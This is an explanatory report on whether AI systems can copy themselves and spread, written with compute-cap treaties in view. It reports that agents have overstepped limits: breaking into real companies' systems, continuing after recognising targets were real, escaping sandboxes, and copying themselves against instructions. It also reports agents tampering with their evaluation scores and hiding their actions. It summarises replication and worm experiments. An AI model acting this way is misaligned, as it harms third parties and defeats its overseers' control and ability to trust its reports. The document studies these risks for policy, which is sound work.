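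In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this trigger to a checkpoint in the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). A model reaches the checkpoint if it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but it would no longer have to apply ASL-3 automatically. The checkpoint is meant to give early warning of AI that automates AI research, and of AI that earns money and uses it to run copies of itself in large operations that are hard to shut down.

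Anthropic said in the policy's list of changes that it had originally chosen replication to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the abilities it had first considered would not require ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the company for not explaining the change. This is slightly unfair, since Anthropic did give a reason, though without supporting evidence.

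The third version took effect in February 2026 and, Air and colleagues report, drops replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes this version as a comprehensive rewrite built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, and gives no separate reason for removing replication.

OpenAI began with a stricter rule in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which placed replication in a tracked category called model autonomy, with four levels of risk. A model would reach the highest level, "critical", if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", steal its own weights, or conduct AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI reasoned that people would find such a model very difficult to control and that it might adapt to attempts to shut it down. The company promised to continue developing a model only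 if it scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI would therefore have had to stop developing a model that could still replicate in this way, which is close to what a cap would require of all developers.

OpenAI split up that category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but made autonomous replication and long-range autonomy research categories, which the company studies without setting thresholds that hold back a release.

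OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and it must be possible to measure the capability in a way that closely follows the danger. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it moved replication because its threat models (accounts of how a capability would lead to harm) were "not yet sufficiently mature", and that replication could qualify for tracking later.

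The 2025 framework also redefined ARA as surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm, without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An agent that spread through advanced hacking would therefore fall mainly under the cybersecurity rules. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it makes ARA a narrow category, and a model could replicate quite well without meeting the definition.

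Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change. He agreed that autonomy and replication were distinct threats, but he thought OpenAI was clearly wrong to call them immature, because autonomy was improving rapidly and the RepliBench results had come out that same week. His objection is a good one on measurement, since OpenAI could use RepliBench to track progress towards replication. But RepliBench didn't include the worked-out account OpenAI also wanted of how a replicating model would kill thousands of people or do comparable damage.

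In August 2026 OpenAI said it was revising its framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated Astra the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This hacking ability led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards for Astra, its newest model. The same ability would help an agent at level two and beyond, but it would not by itself supply the money, hardware and ability to persist that level three requires.

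### What a treaty could test

Anthropic judged early signs of replication too mild to justify ASL-3, a set of safeguards that still allows a developer to train and sell the model. A worldwide training cap is far more drastic, so by Anthropic's reasoning, justifying one would require a higher level of replication than the company's original trigger. OpenAI's reason would count against a cap even at the highest level of replication, because OpenAI doubted that anyone had yet explained clearly enough how replication would lead to severe harm.

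Neither company claimed that a model capable of level three would be safe. Both sell the models their thresholds would hold back. All these changes also came before Air and colleagues published their results in May 2026. Treaty drafters should take the companies' reasons seriously, but needn't treat the decisions as evidence that replication has become less dangerous.

The levels differ in how easily an inspector could test them. Level one is easy to test because the inspector needs only a few machines and a clear rule for when a copy counts as working. Level two is also testable, but the treaty would have to specify the target machines, because laboratories will interpret "weakly defended" differently and targets that are hard one year may be easy the next. A realistic test of level three would need real money, real servers and people trying to shut the agent down over weeks or months. If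 the agent evaded shutdown, the evaluators would have caused the accident the treaty is supposed to prevent. The AI Security Institute already considers end-to-end tests in realistic security environments a significant challenge because real systems are so complex.

A treaty could respond by setting its legal limit at level two and treating success there as a warning of level three, but this would block some models that could never have survived in the wild. It could instead ban models that pass a set of component tests for level three. These tests would be safer to run but could have the problems with separate scores described above.

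The treaty would have to specify how many attempts an agent gets, what scaffolding it uses and what happens when it refuses. For the capabilities it does track, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, gives it the best scaffolding available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what others might later get out of the model. An inspector who tested the developer's ordinary version instead could pass a model simply because it refused to take part.

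The treaty would also need to specify a success rate, and even a low rate could be enough for the copies to multiply. Suppose each copy makes ten attempts to replicate before somebody shuts it down, and 15% of the attempts succeed. Each copy then leaves 1.5 new copies on average, and the population grows. If defenders shut each copy down after five attempts, the average falls to 0.75 and the population shrinks. The same model could therefore be dangerous or harmless depending on how quickly people respond, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

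The hardest part is turning a test result into a FLOP limit, because the drafters would have to choose the size of the safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for such a margin, a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the threshold of concern. Anthropic removed the figure in its 2024 policy, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. In its account of the first year, it also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin and had relied on observation and rough predictions. A company that misjudges its buffer can revise its policy within months, but a treaty's margin would be much harder to correct because every party would have to agree to the change.

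## Have AI models copied themselves from machine to machine in tests?

AI models have copied themselves onto other machines in several tests, and one experiment produced a chain of copies on servers in four countries. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first complete copies in December 2024. Their agents already had access to the place they were copying to. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a research nonprofit, reported agents that first broke into the machines they copied themselves to. In almost every test, the researchers told the agent to copy itself and had suitable hardware waiting. None of these agents had to earn money to pay for hardware or survive people's attempts to remove them.

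### Copying within one computer

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested agents built from two open-weight models, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They chose models they could run themselves because an agent built on a closed model, such as OpenAI's o1, could copy only its scaffolding, not the model, and the copy would stop working if OpenAI cut off access. They counted a run as successful if the copy could do everything the original could, kept running and did not depend on the original.

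Each agent had a command line and a folder containing its own weights and scaffolding. The researchers told it to replicate itself on the local device and then left it alone. The agent had to find out what it consisted of, start a second copy of the model and get a second copy of the scaffolding working with it, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. Llama succeeded in five of ten runs and Qwen in nine of ten, and neither model ever refused.

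Ten runs per model give only a rough estimate of the true rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from about 60% to 98% for Qwen, so the gap between the two models could be partly due to chance. Some failures were basic. In three runs Llama never found a way to replicate, for example because it didn't account for the copy needing a running model of its own. In another failed run, the agent responded to a suspected conflict between two programs by shutting down the one running its own model, which ended the attempt.

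In all 20 runs, the original and the copy were on the same isolated computer. Pan and colleagues had earlier run a pilot with two computers on a local network, using compressed versions of the models, and an agent copied itself from one to the other. They give no success rate for the pilot, so the 50% and 90% figures describe copying within a single computer. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critical post on LessWrong, wrongly describes these 20 runs as copying across a network.

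The post's claim that the task was rather trivial is better supported. The agents mostly copied files, ran scripts and checked for errors, all of which language models do well. They also fell short of ARA because they never earned money or acquired computing power. Pan and colleagues left those abilities for later work and replied that their task was about as complex as the ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used when they judged the risk to be low. The post accepts that the narrower ability to self-copy is plausibly proven. It adds that developers would struggle to train a model to refuse such a task without making it worse at ordinary computer work, which involves the same routine steps.

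### Copying into a new environment

In March 2025 the Fudan group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested 32 models ten times each. This time the agent had to obtain a new place to run by logging in to a service that allocated computing space, then move its files there, install the software it needed and start the copy. The researchers had left some necessary software off the agent's list of requirements, so it had to notice what was missing. Large models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

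The agents still had a lot of help. The prompt contained the address of the service and the login details. The new space was a container, a sealed-off software environment that looks like a separate machine to the agent. This one ran on the same physical server, and one of the server's eight AI chips was set aside for the copy.

Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once, although the study's discussion section gives the number as nine. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B both had success rates of 70%. Qwen2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three runs out of ten. The earliest successful model came out in June 2024.

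More capable models generally succeeded more often. Success rates correlated at 0.69 with scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark of skills such as coding and reasoning, and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. That score may not be a sharp boundary, because ten runs can easily miss a rare success. A model that copies itself in 5% of attempts would have about a 60% chance of failing all ten runs, so some of the 21 systems that failed may also have been able to copy themselves.

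The researchers then gave Qwen2.5 72B harder targets, which lacked basic software, had too little disk space or had other programs using the connections it needed. The agent installed the software, stopped the other programs and deleted files to make room. This is a limited form of the adaptation that ARA requires. On a real machine, stopping programs and deleting files would have damaged somebody else's work. The study reports successful runs but no success rates for these conditions.

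The paper's answer to the objection about supplied access is that acquiring resources and replicating are separate abilities. People already let agents manage other machines, and an agent may come across login details in the files it reads. This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of level one, copying to a machine the agent may already use. It doesn't explain how a copy would keep access to a machine after the owner noticed the copy.

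OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their more advanced models failed at most tasks related to replication. The Fudan researchers suspect poor elicitation and criticise the companies for publishing too little about their scaffolding for anyone to check. The tasks also differed from Fudan's. OpenAI, for instance, asked models to install a small open-weight model rather than themselves, and to build a web service that used the Bitcoin network to check its users. Both companies relied on component tests, so their results don't contradict Fudan's.

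### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at Palisade, required agents to break into the target machine, which the Fudan agents did not have to do. They built four web applications, each with one deliberate security flaw. The prompt named the target and told the agent to take full control of it and set up a working copy of a model there. The agent had to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it. It had ordinary command-line tools and could act without asking for approval. A run counted as successful if the copy on the target answered a request.

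The researchers did more than 1,000 runs with 22 versions of the prompt, which differed in the stated purpose of the exercise and in how much information they gave the agent about what to copy. Most runs took place between two containers on one server, as in the second Fudan study. After breaking in, an open-weight model started a second agent to do the copying, because a single agent tended to run out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. The closed models did both jobs in one session.

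The targets were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each stored the machine's login details where the flaw would expose them, which real web applications rarely do, and none had the filters, limits and alarms that a company would normally add. Air and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the flaws are of types that often turn up in real software, that AI hacking skills are improving, and that their main contribution concerns the copying that follows a break-in. They named the targets to keep the agents inside the experiment, and gave explicit instructions because they were measuring what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do.

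The table gives the results for the first target.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Rate excluding refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
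| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues use the rates that exclude refusals as their main results. This is the right choice for an open-weight model, since users can train it not to refuse. The rate over all runs is a better guide to what a user would get from a closed model whose developer controls access. For GPT-5.4, that rate is less than half the rate that excludes refusals.

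Refusals were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second and 78% of the time at the third stage. The researchers suspected that the target's name was causing the refusals at the third stage. Describing the purpose differently sometimes got a Qwen model to comply.

### What the closed models copied

Claude and GPT did not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. Instead, the researchers put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B on the agent's starting machine and had Claude and GPT install them on the target machine. To copy itself, Claude would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic and then find hardware powerful enough to run them.

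The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which a strong agent can break into an easy target and leave a weaker agent there. The next attempt would depend on Qwen's abilities, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded only 19% of the time. Air and colleagues present the closed models' results as an estimate of what open-weight models will achieve when they catch up. The forecast is reasonable, but it assumes that future open-weight models will be about as good as Opus 4.6 at this work and still fit on the available hardware.

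The closed models found it harder to produce a working copy than to break into the target. Excluding refusals, the six models gained full control of the target in 264 of 277 runs but produced a working copy in only 49. Claude Opus 4 broke in on all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only eight and got two copies working. GPT-5 took control of the target in 45 of 47 runs but never got a model running on it. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, over nine months, came entirely from copying.

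Moving large files and installing software are ordinary system administration. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve these skills, so a model may get better at replication without anybody training it to hack. Because copying uses these ordinary skills, the weakness of the targets is a less serious objection to the findings about copying, but it is still a serious objection to any claim about break-ins on real networks.

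Air and colleagues say that late failures usually happened because the agent ran out of context or a transfer took too long, and seldom because it lacked ability. But managing long tasks within limited context is itself an ability an agent would need outside a test. Still, an engineer might fix such failures with better scaffolding. The researchers had not tuned theirs for any particular open-weight model or fine-tuned any model for replication, so a determined group could probably get higher success rates from the same models.

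Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-5.4 both scored 33%, a match the paper emphasizes. These equal scores don't show that the models are equally capable, because they did different tasks. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own, much smaller set of weights and had a second agent to help, while GPT-5.4 worked alone and had to install about 119 gigabytes. For a training cap, the more important result is that a model with 27 billion parameters completed the whole sequence 16 times.

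### Two models of the same size

Qwen3.5-35B and its successor Qwen3.6-35B allow a closer comparison because they have the same total number of parameters, use the same number for each token, and ran on the same type of chip with the same scaffolding. The older model produced no working copies in 25 runs, and the newer one produced four in 31, or 13%.

These samples are too small to establish that the newer model is better at the full task. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail 25 times in a row about 7% of the time. If the two models were equally good and the four successes fell at random among the 56 runs, all four would go to the newer model about 9% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which also counts lopsided results in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.12, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

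The intermediate results are stronger. Qwen3.5-35B took control of the target in nine of 25 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 25 of 31, a difference that chance would produce well under 1% of the time. The older model also never found the weights it was supposed to copy, even after breaking in. So the newer model was almost certainly better at breaking in, the first half of the task, and may well have been better at the second half. The two models have the same number of parameters, so inspectors could not have predicted the improvement from that number. It is unclear from this comparison whether the improvement came from more training or from better methods, and a cap would affect only the amount of training.

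### A chain across four countries

A copy is more worrying if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues first tested this in stages with Qwen3.5-122B. They saved a successful copy, restarted it as the attacker and gave it a new target with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in ten of 114 runs at the second stage and in six of 94 at the third. In separate runs, the agent that set up the copy launched the next attack itself. Two of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy, as did one of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

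They then ran a chain of copies across four virtual machines rented from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene after that. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights, scaffolding and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same on the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same on the Indian one, each exploiting a different flaw. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

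This was the clearest case of copying between separate machines, since the agents couldn't rely on a shared server. But it was a single chain, and the paper gives no success rate for such chains. If each step worked 33% of the time, as on the first target, about one attempt in 27 would complete all three steps.

The researchers also gave each machine a setting that led the agent to the next target, and made sure each target had a suitable chip. Air and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have the right hardware, and that finding ones an agent could also break into is probably the main bottleneck outside tests. They expect this to get easier as capable models get smaller and more servers have AI chips, but they did not test how well an agent can search for targets.

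Nobody was defending the machines either. Air and colleagues reply that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report. That comparison probably makes the agent seem harder to catch than it is. The median covers all kinds of intrusion, including those by people taking care to stay hidden, and an agent that moves a huge file and then keeps an expensive chip busy is fairly conspicuous. The researchers list these signs but point out that large transfers and busy chips are routine in organisations that work with AI, which are also the most likely to own suitable machines.

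In some runs the agent found that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and downloaded the weights from there instead of copying them from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. An open-weight model that spreads this way needs to copy only its scaffolding and instructions.

### A worm that keeps trying

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study from the University of Toronto and other institutions, examined a population of copies rather than a single chain, which can break when one attempt fails. The researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by itself, from one machine into an isolated virtual network of varied computers. The worm used a language model small enough to run on a single chip. Individual copies often failed to break in, but the active copies kept retrying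 difficult targets until an attack worked.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives figures in his newsletter for what appears to be the same experiment. The agents found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it about 53% of the time and copied themselves about 88% of the time. If each rate applies only to attempts that passed the previous stage, about 37% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. The agents had ready-made tools for the copying steps, which may explain why copying was their easiest stage, although it was the hardest for most of the closed models in Palisade's tests.

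### Which levels the tests reached

The evidence for level one is strong. Several open-weight models have copied themselves to places they were allowed to use, and two Fudan studies with different set-ups both found this. Most of the counted runs stayed within one physical server, but the pilot between two computers and Palisade's chain make it unlikely that the results depended on using a single server.

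AI models have also reached level two, breaking into a weakly defended machine, if "weakly defended" means the machine has a single flaw and no further defenses. Palisade's results come from several models and hundreds of runs, so they aren't a fluke. They don't show how often the same agents would succeed against an ordinary company server with a firewall and someone watching the logs.

Nobody has shown level three, where copies survive and spread indefinitely despite efforts to stop them. Palisade's researchers paid for every machine in the chain and could have switched any of them off. The agents earned no money, had no reason to hide and never had to replace removed copies.

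Such a population would also need enough targets. Each copy has to find about three suitable machines to replace itself at a 33% success rate, about five at 19%, and about sixteen at the 6% rate in Palisade's third stage. Palisade has published a growth simulator, but users must supply the number of targets, and no experiment has measured how many an agent could find.

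## Do AI systems try to spread or escape without being told to?

AI agents have copied themselves without being told to, mostly when extra copies were a sensible way to do their assigned task. In 2026, agents also broke into real companies' systems, some after breaking out of a test environment. No model in these incidents kept itself running outside its developer's control. People might also release a replicating agent on purpose, in which case it would hardly matter what the agent would have done unprompted.

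### Why propensity matters for a cap

Propensity is whether a system tries to do something, as opposed to whether it can. A training-compute cap may keep a model from learning how to replicate, but it doesn't affect what the model does with the skills it has. If capable models almost never replicated unless somebody asked them to, a government could concentrate on the people who might ask, and the case for banning the models would be weaker.

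Most replication tests can't show whether AI systems would spread without being told to, because the researchers told the agent to copy itself. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) criticises earlier studies for this, and its own experiment gives agents ordinary jobs in which copying themselves might help. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports fuller results from the same laboratory.

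### Copying to get a job done

Zhang and colleagues ran each agent as a service on a cluster, a group of machines whose control software can run several copies of a service at once. The agent could give commands to that software. The researchers tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 21 set-ups. They ran each set-up ten times in each of two settings and never mentioned copying in the instructions.

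In the first setting, the agent had to keep its workload at a healthy level while simulated demand rose. Three copies were enough. In the second, an automated process kept removing copies of the agent's service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The agent could add copies to the group being shut down, though they wouldn't last, or start a separate group, which the researchers call an escape.

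The table gives the share of runs with each outcome for seven of the models, without extended reasoning where there was a choice.

| Model | Heavy demand: copied itself | Heavy demand: too many copies | Removal: copied itself | Removal: too many copies | Removal: escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
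| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In each setting, 18 of the 21 set-ups copied themselves at least once. Fourteen made too many copies at least once under heavy demand, and 11 did so when copies were being removed. These counts are presumably the basis for the paper's headline claim that over half the agents show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. "Pronounced" is too strong for some set-ups, which made too many copies in only one run out of ten. Seven made too many in at least half their runs under heavy demand, and eight did when copies were being removed.

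The word "uncontrolled" is also debatable. Engineers normally handle heavy demand by adding copies, and Zhang and colleagues accept this as a legitimate solution. In the second setting, they scored an escape as completing the task correctly. All the copies stayed on a cluster that the agent was allowed to manage, and the closed models copied only their scaffolding. The experiment is better evidence of poor judgment in managing computers than of an urge to survive.

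The results were more worrying in a variation on the first setting, in which the researchers told four of the agents that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini went from copying itself in nine runs to two. But Qwen3-32B still copied itself in nine runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten, although the paper's text says that the Claude models complied perfectly. The instruction was somewhat confusing, since a service can't run without using resources, but starting more copies clearly went against it.

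The researchers then added a threat that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. They conclude that this threat can make a model disregard its constraints. Their evidence is that o4-mini copied itself in three runs instead of two, which could easily be chance. The other three models copied themselves as often as before.

Zhang and colleagues place their study in a line of research on agents whose goals differ from what their users intend. An early example is *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*, by Meinke and colleagues (2024). Later work looked at models that resist shutdown.

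### Breaking in and breaking out

By the autumn of 2026, news reports were using words like "rogue" and "escaped" for very different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape, and infiltration from inside. Only full escape would come close to ARA. An agent breaks in when it enters a system it has no permission to use, and breaks out when it leaves an environment meant to contain it. Sourbut wrote in October that both had already happened, while full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

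In the best-known case, Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers, but it didn't know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to Miner's *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, without the usual safeguards. The models got out onto the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted internally, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

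METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the incident in August, and The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* summarises their findings. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared discoveries. Some of their tasks were practically impossible to complete as intended. Many agents reached Hugging Face while looking for information to help them finish the tasks or get around the evaluation, and some tried to interfere with their scores or hide what they were doing.

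After that disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each run, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. It therefore reached the real systems without having to break out of the test environment.

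The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database of customer or business records in live use. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, and never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
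- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The package in the Mythos 5 incident spread to other machines, but it was ordinary malicious code and contained no copy of Claude, so the model did not replicate itself. The model was also far from supporting itself in that run. To open an account, it needed a phone number. It tried several ways to get the money for one, but failed and had to find a free email service instead.

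Anthropic says that no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it was still arranging an independent review by METR when it published the report. But its account fits the details, since every run was an attempt to complete the assigned task.

Some outside experts interpret the OpenAI case in a similar way. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not run amok. A law and ethics scholar argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026) that developers who don't specify limits shouldn't be surprised when software tries every available route to its objective. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it carried on after recognising that the system was real.

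An agent can replicate without wanting to survive. OpenAI's agents sought internet access because it helped with a test, and an agent might copy itself for the same reason, as those on the cluster did. But an agent that copies itself to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep the copies running afterwards. The incidents show that agents will act on real systems without permission, but not that a model would try to sustain itself outside its developer's control, or that it could.

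### Later cases and a test of temptation

More incidents became public after July. In August the AI Security Institute said that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had targeted real people and organisations during its tests. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the models had tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project. On September 20, OpenAI's newest model broke out of another test environment. The company has notified dozens of third parties about possible effects on their systems. Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened* cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The public record is therefore incomplete, and a more serious case could still emerge.

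On November 24 Anthropic published Siren, a set of more than 1,700 scenarios that measure how often Claude leaves a sandbox, or sealed-off environment. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes the method. The model gets a routine job in a sandbox with a deliberate, easily found flaw, and something useful for the job, such as a file or a password, is outside. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave. Some jobs can't be finished without leaving.

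Four recent Claude models looked outside their sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found, in ways that no reasonable reading of the instructions allowed, in 0.6% to 1.6%. This misuse was much more common in two earlier models, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Describing the sandbox to the models and giving them six explicit rules cut attempts to leave it by 68% to 96%.

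These results suggest that developers can reduce this behaviour considerably without making models less capable, which a cap can't do. But Anthropic couldn't fully explain the improvement. It found signs that one of the recent models, Sonnet 5.5, suspected a test in 67% of scenarios, and it can't tell whether this is why the models behaved better. It also warns that the percentages don't estimate how often this behaviour occurs in real use. Even a low rate adds up when a model does a lot of work. At 0.6%, a thousand opportunities for misuse would lead to about six cases. Siren also tests only whether a model leaves a sandbox, not whether it then copies itself.

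These autumn reports don't change Sourbut's classification. At the end of November, Miner, who is compiling the year's public disclosures, sorted the "escaped AI" stories into four kinds. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are two of them, Siren is the third, and the fourth is a set of flaws that security researchers found in coding tools. In those flaws, the agent stays in its sandbox, but a trusted program outside runs something the agent wrote. None of the four kinds involves a model surviving on its own.

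### Releasing an agent on purpose

A model that would never replicate unprompted may still do so when somebody asks, as happened in most of the successful tests. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse, monitor how people use it and cut off their access. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in the three incidents. None of this works for an open-weight model, which people can run privately and train not to refuse.

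Computer viruses and worms, which Sourbut counts as a fact of life online, show that some people will release software that spreads by itself. Many criminals would have little use for an agent that spent its earnings on more copies of itself, but it might appeal to someone who wanted to cause disruption, or who thought that AI systems ought to be free. One such person could be enough. Suppose a million people have a capable open-weight model, and each of them independently has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it with instructions to spread. The chance that at least one does so is:

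1 − (1 − 10^−6)^(10^6) ≈ 0.63, or 63%

If anyone can download a model, the argument for a cap doesn't depend on whether AI systems tend to spread on their own, because someone could deliberately set one up to spread. But deliberate release also makes the limit harder to choose. A person can pay for an agent's first servers, open its accounts and step in when it gets stuck, so the agent needs less ability than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) requires. A cap set just below the compute needed to train a model capable of ARA could still allow one that spreads with a little human help.

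## How much training compute did the successful models use?

Of the models that have copied themselves and have a usable compute estimate, Qwen2.5 14B used the least training compute, at about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, only slightly above the cap in the strictest treaty drafts. GPT-4 used about 13 times as much, yet in 2023 it completed only the easiest replication tasks. Three newer Qwen models have broken into weakly defended machines and copied themselves there, and one of them may have used less than 10^24 FLOP. The test results therefore don't identify a level of training compute at which replication begins.

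### Working out the estimates

The formula C = 6ND needs only a model's parameters and its training tokens. *Compute-intensive models*, a public database of large AI models, quotes Meta's figure of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's figure of "up to 18 trillion tokens" for the Qwen2.5 family. Three of the models that copied themselves in the Fudan tests work out as follows:

- Llama 3.1 70B: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
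- Qwen2.5 72B: 6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP
- Qwen2.5 14B: 6 × (14.8 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The last figure falls to 1.5 × 10^24 if the model has exactly 14 billion parameters, the number in its name. It could be lower still, because the training data is given as "up to" 18 trillion tokens, and the smaller models may not have been trained on all of it.

A second estimate for Llama 3.1 70B uses the 7 million H100 chip-hours that Meta reported. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they performed about 10 × 10^24 operations, nearly 60% more than the formula gives. The database lists a value between the two, 7.9 × 10^24. Llama 3.3 70B has the same size, token count and chip-hours, but its listed value is 6.9 × 10^24 because that estimate assumes 30% of peak speed. An inspector would need better records than these to tell whether a model close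 to the limit had exceeded it.

The table lists models that passed an end-to-end replication test. At level one, the model copies itself to a permitted machine, and at level two it must break in first. The level-two rates exclude refusals.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Replication shown | Missing figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.8 billion | Up to 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | Level one, 30% (new container) | Post-training |
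| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.8 billion | Up to 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | Level one, 70% (new container) | Post-training |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 to 6.9 × 10^24 | Level one, at least one run in ten (new container) | Post-training |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 to 7.9 × 10^24 | Level one, 50% (same computer) | Post-training |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | Level one, 90% (same computer) | Post-training |
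| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | Undisclosed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Level one, 70% (new container) | Tokens, post-training |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion, 3 billion active | Not found | Not found | Level two, 13% | Tokens, post-training |
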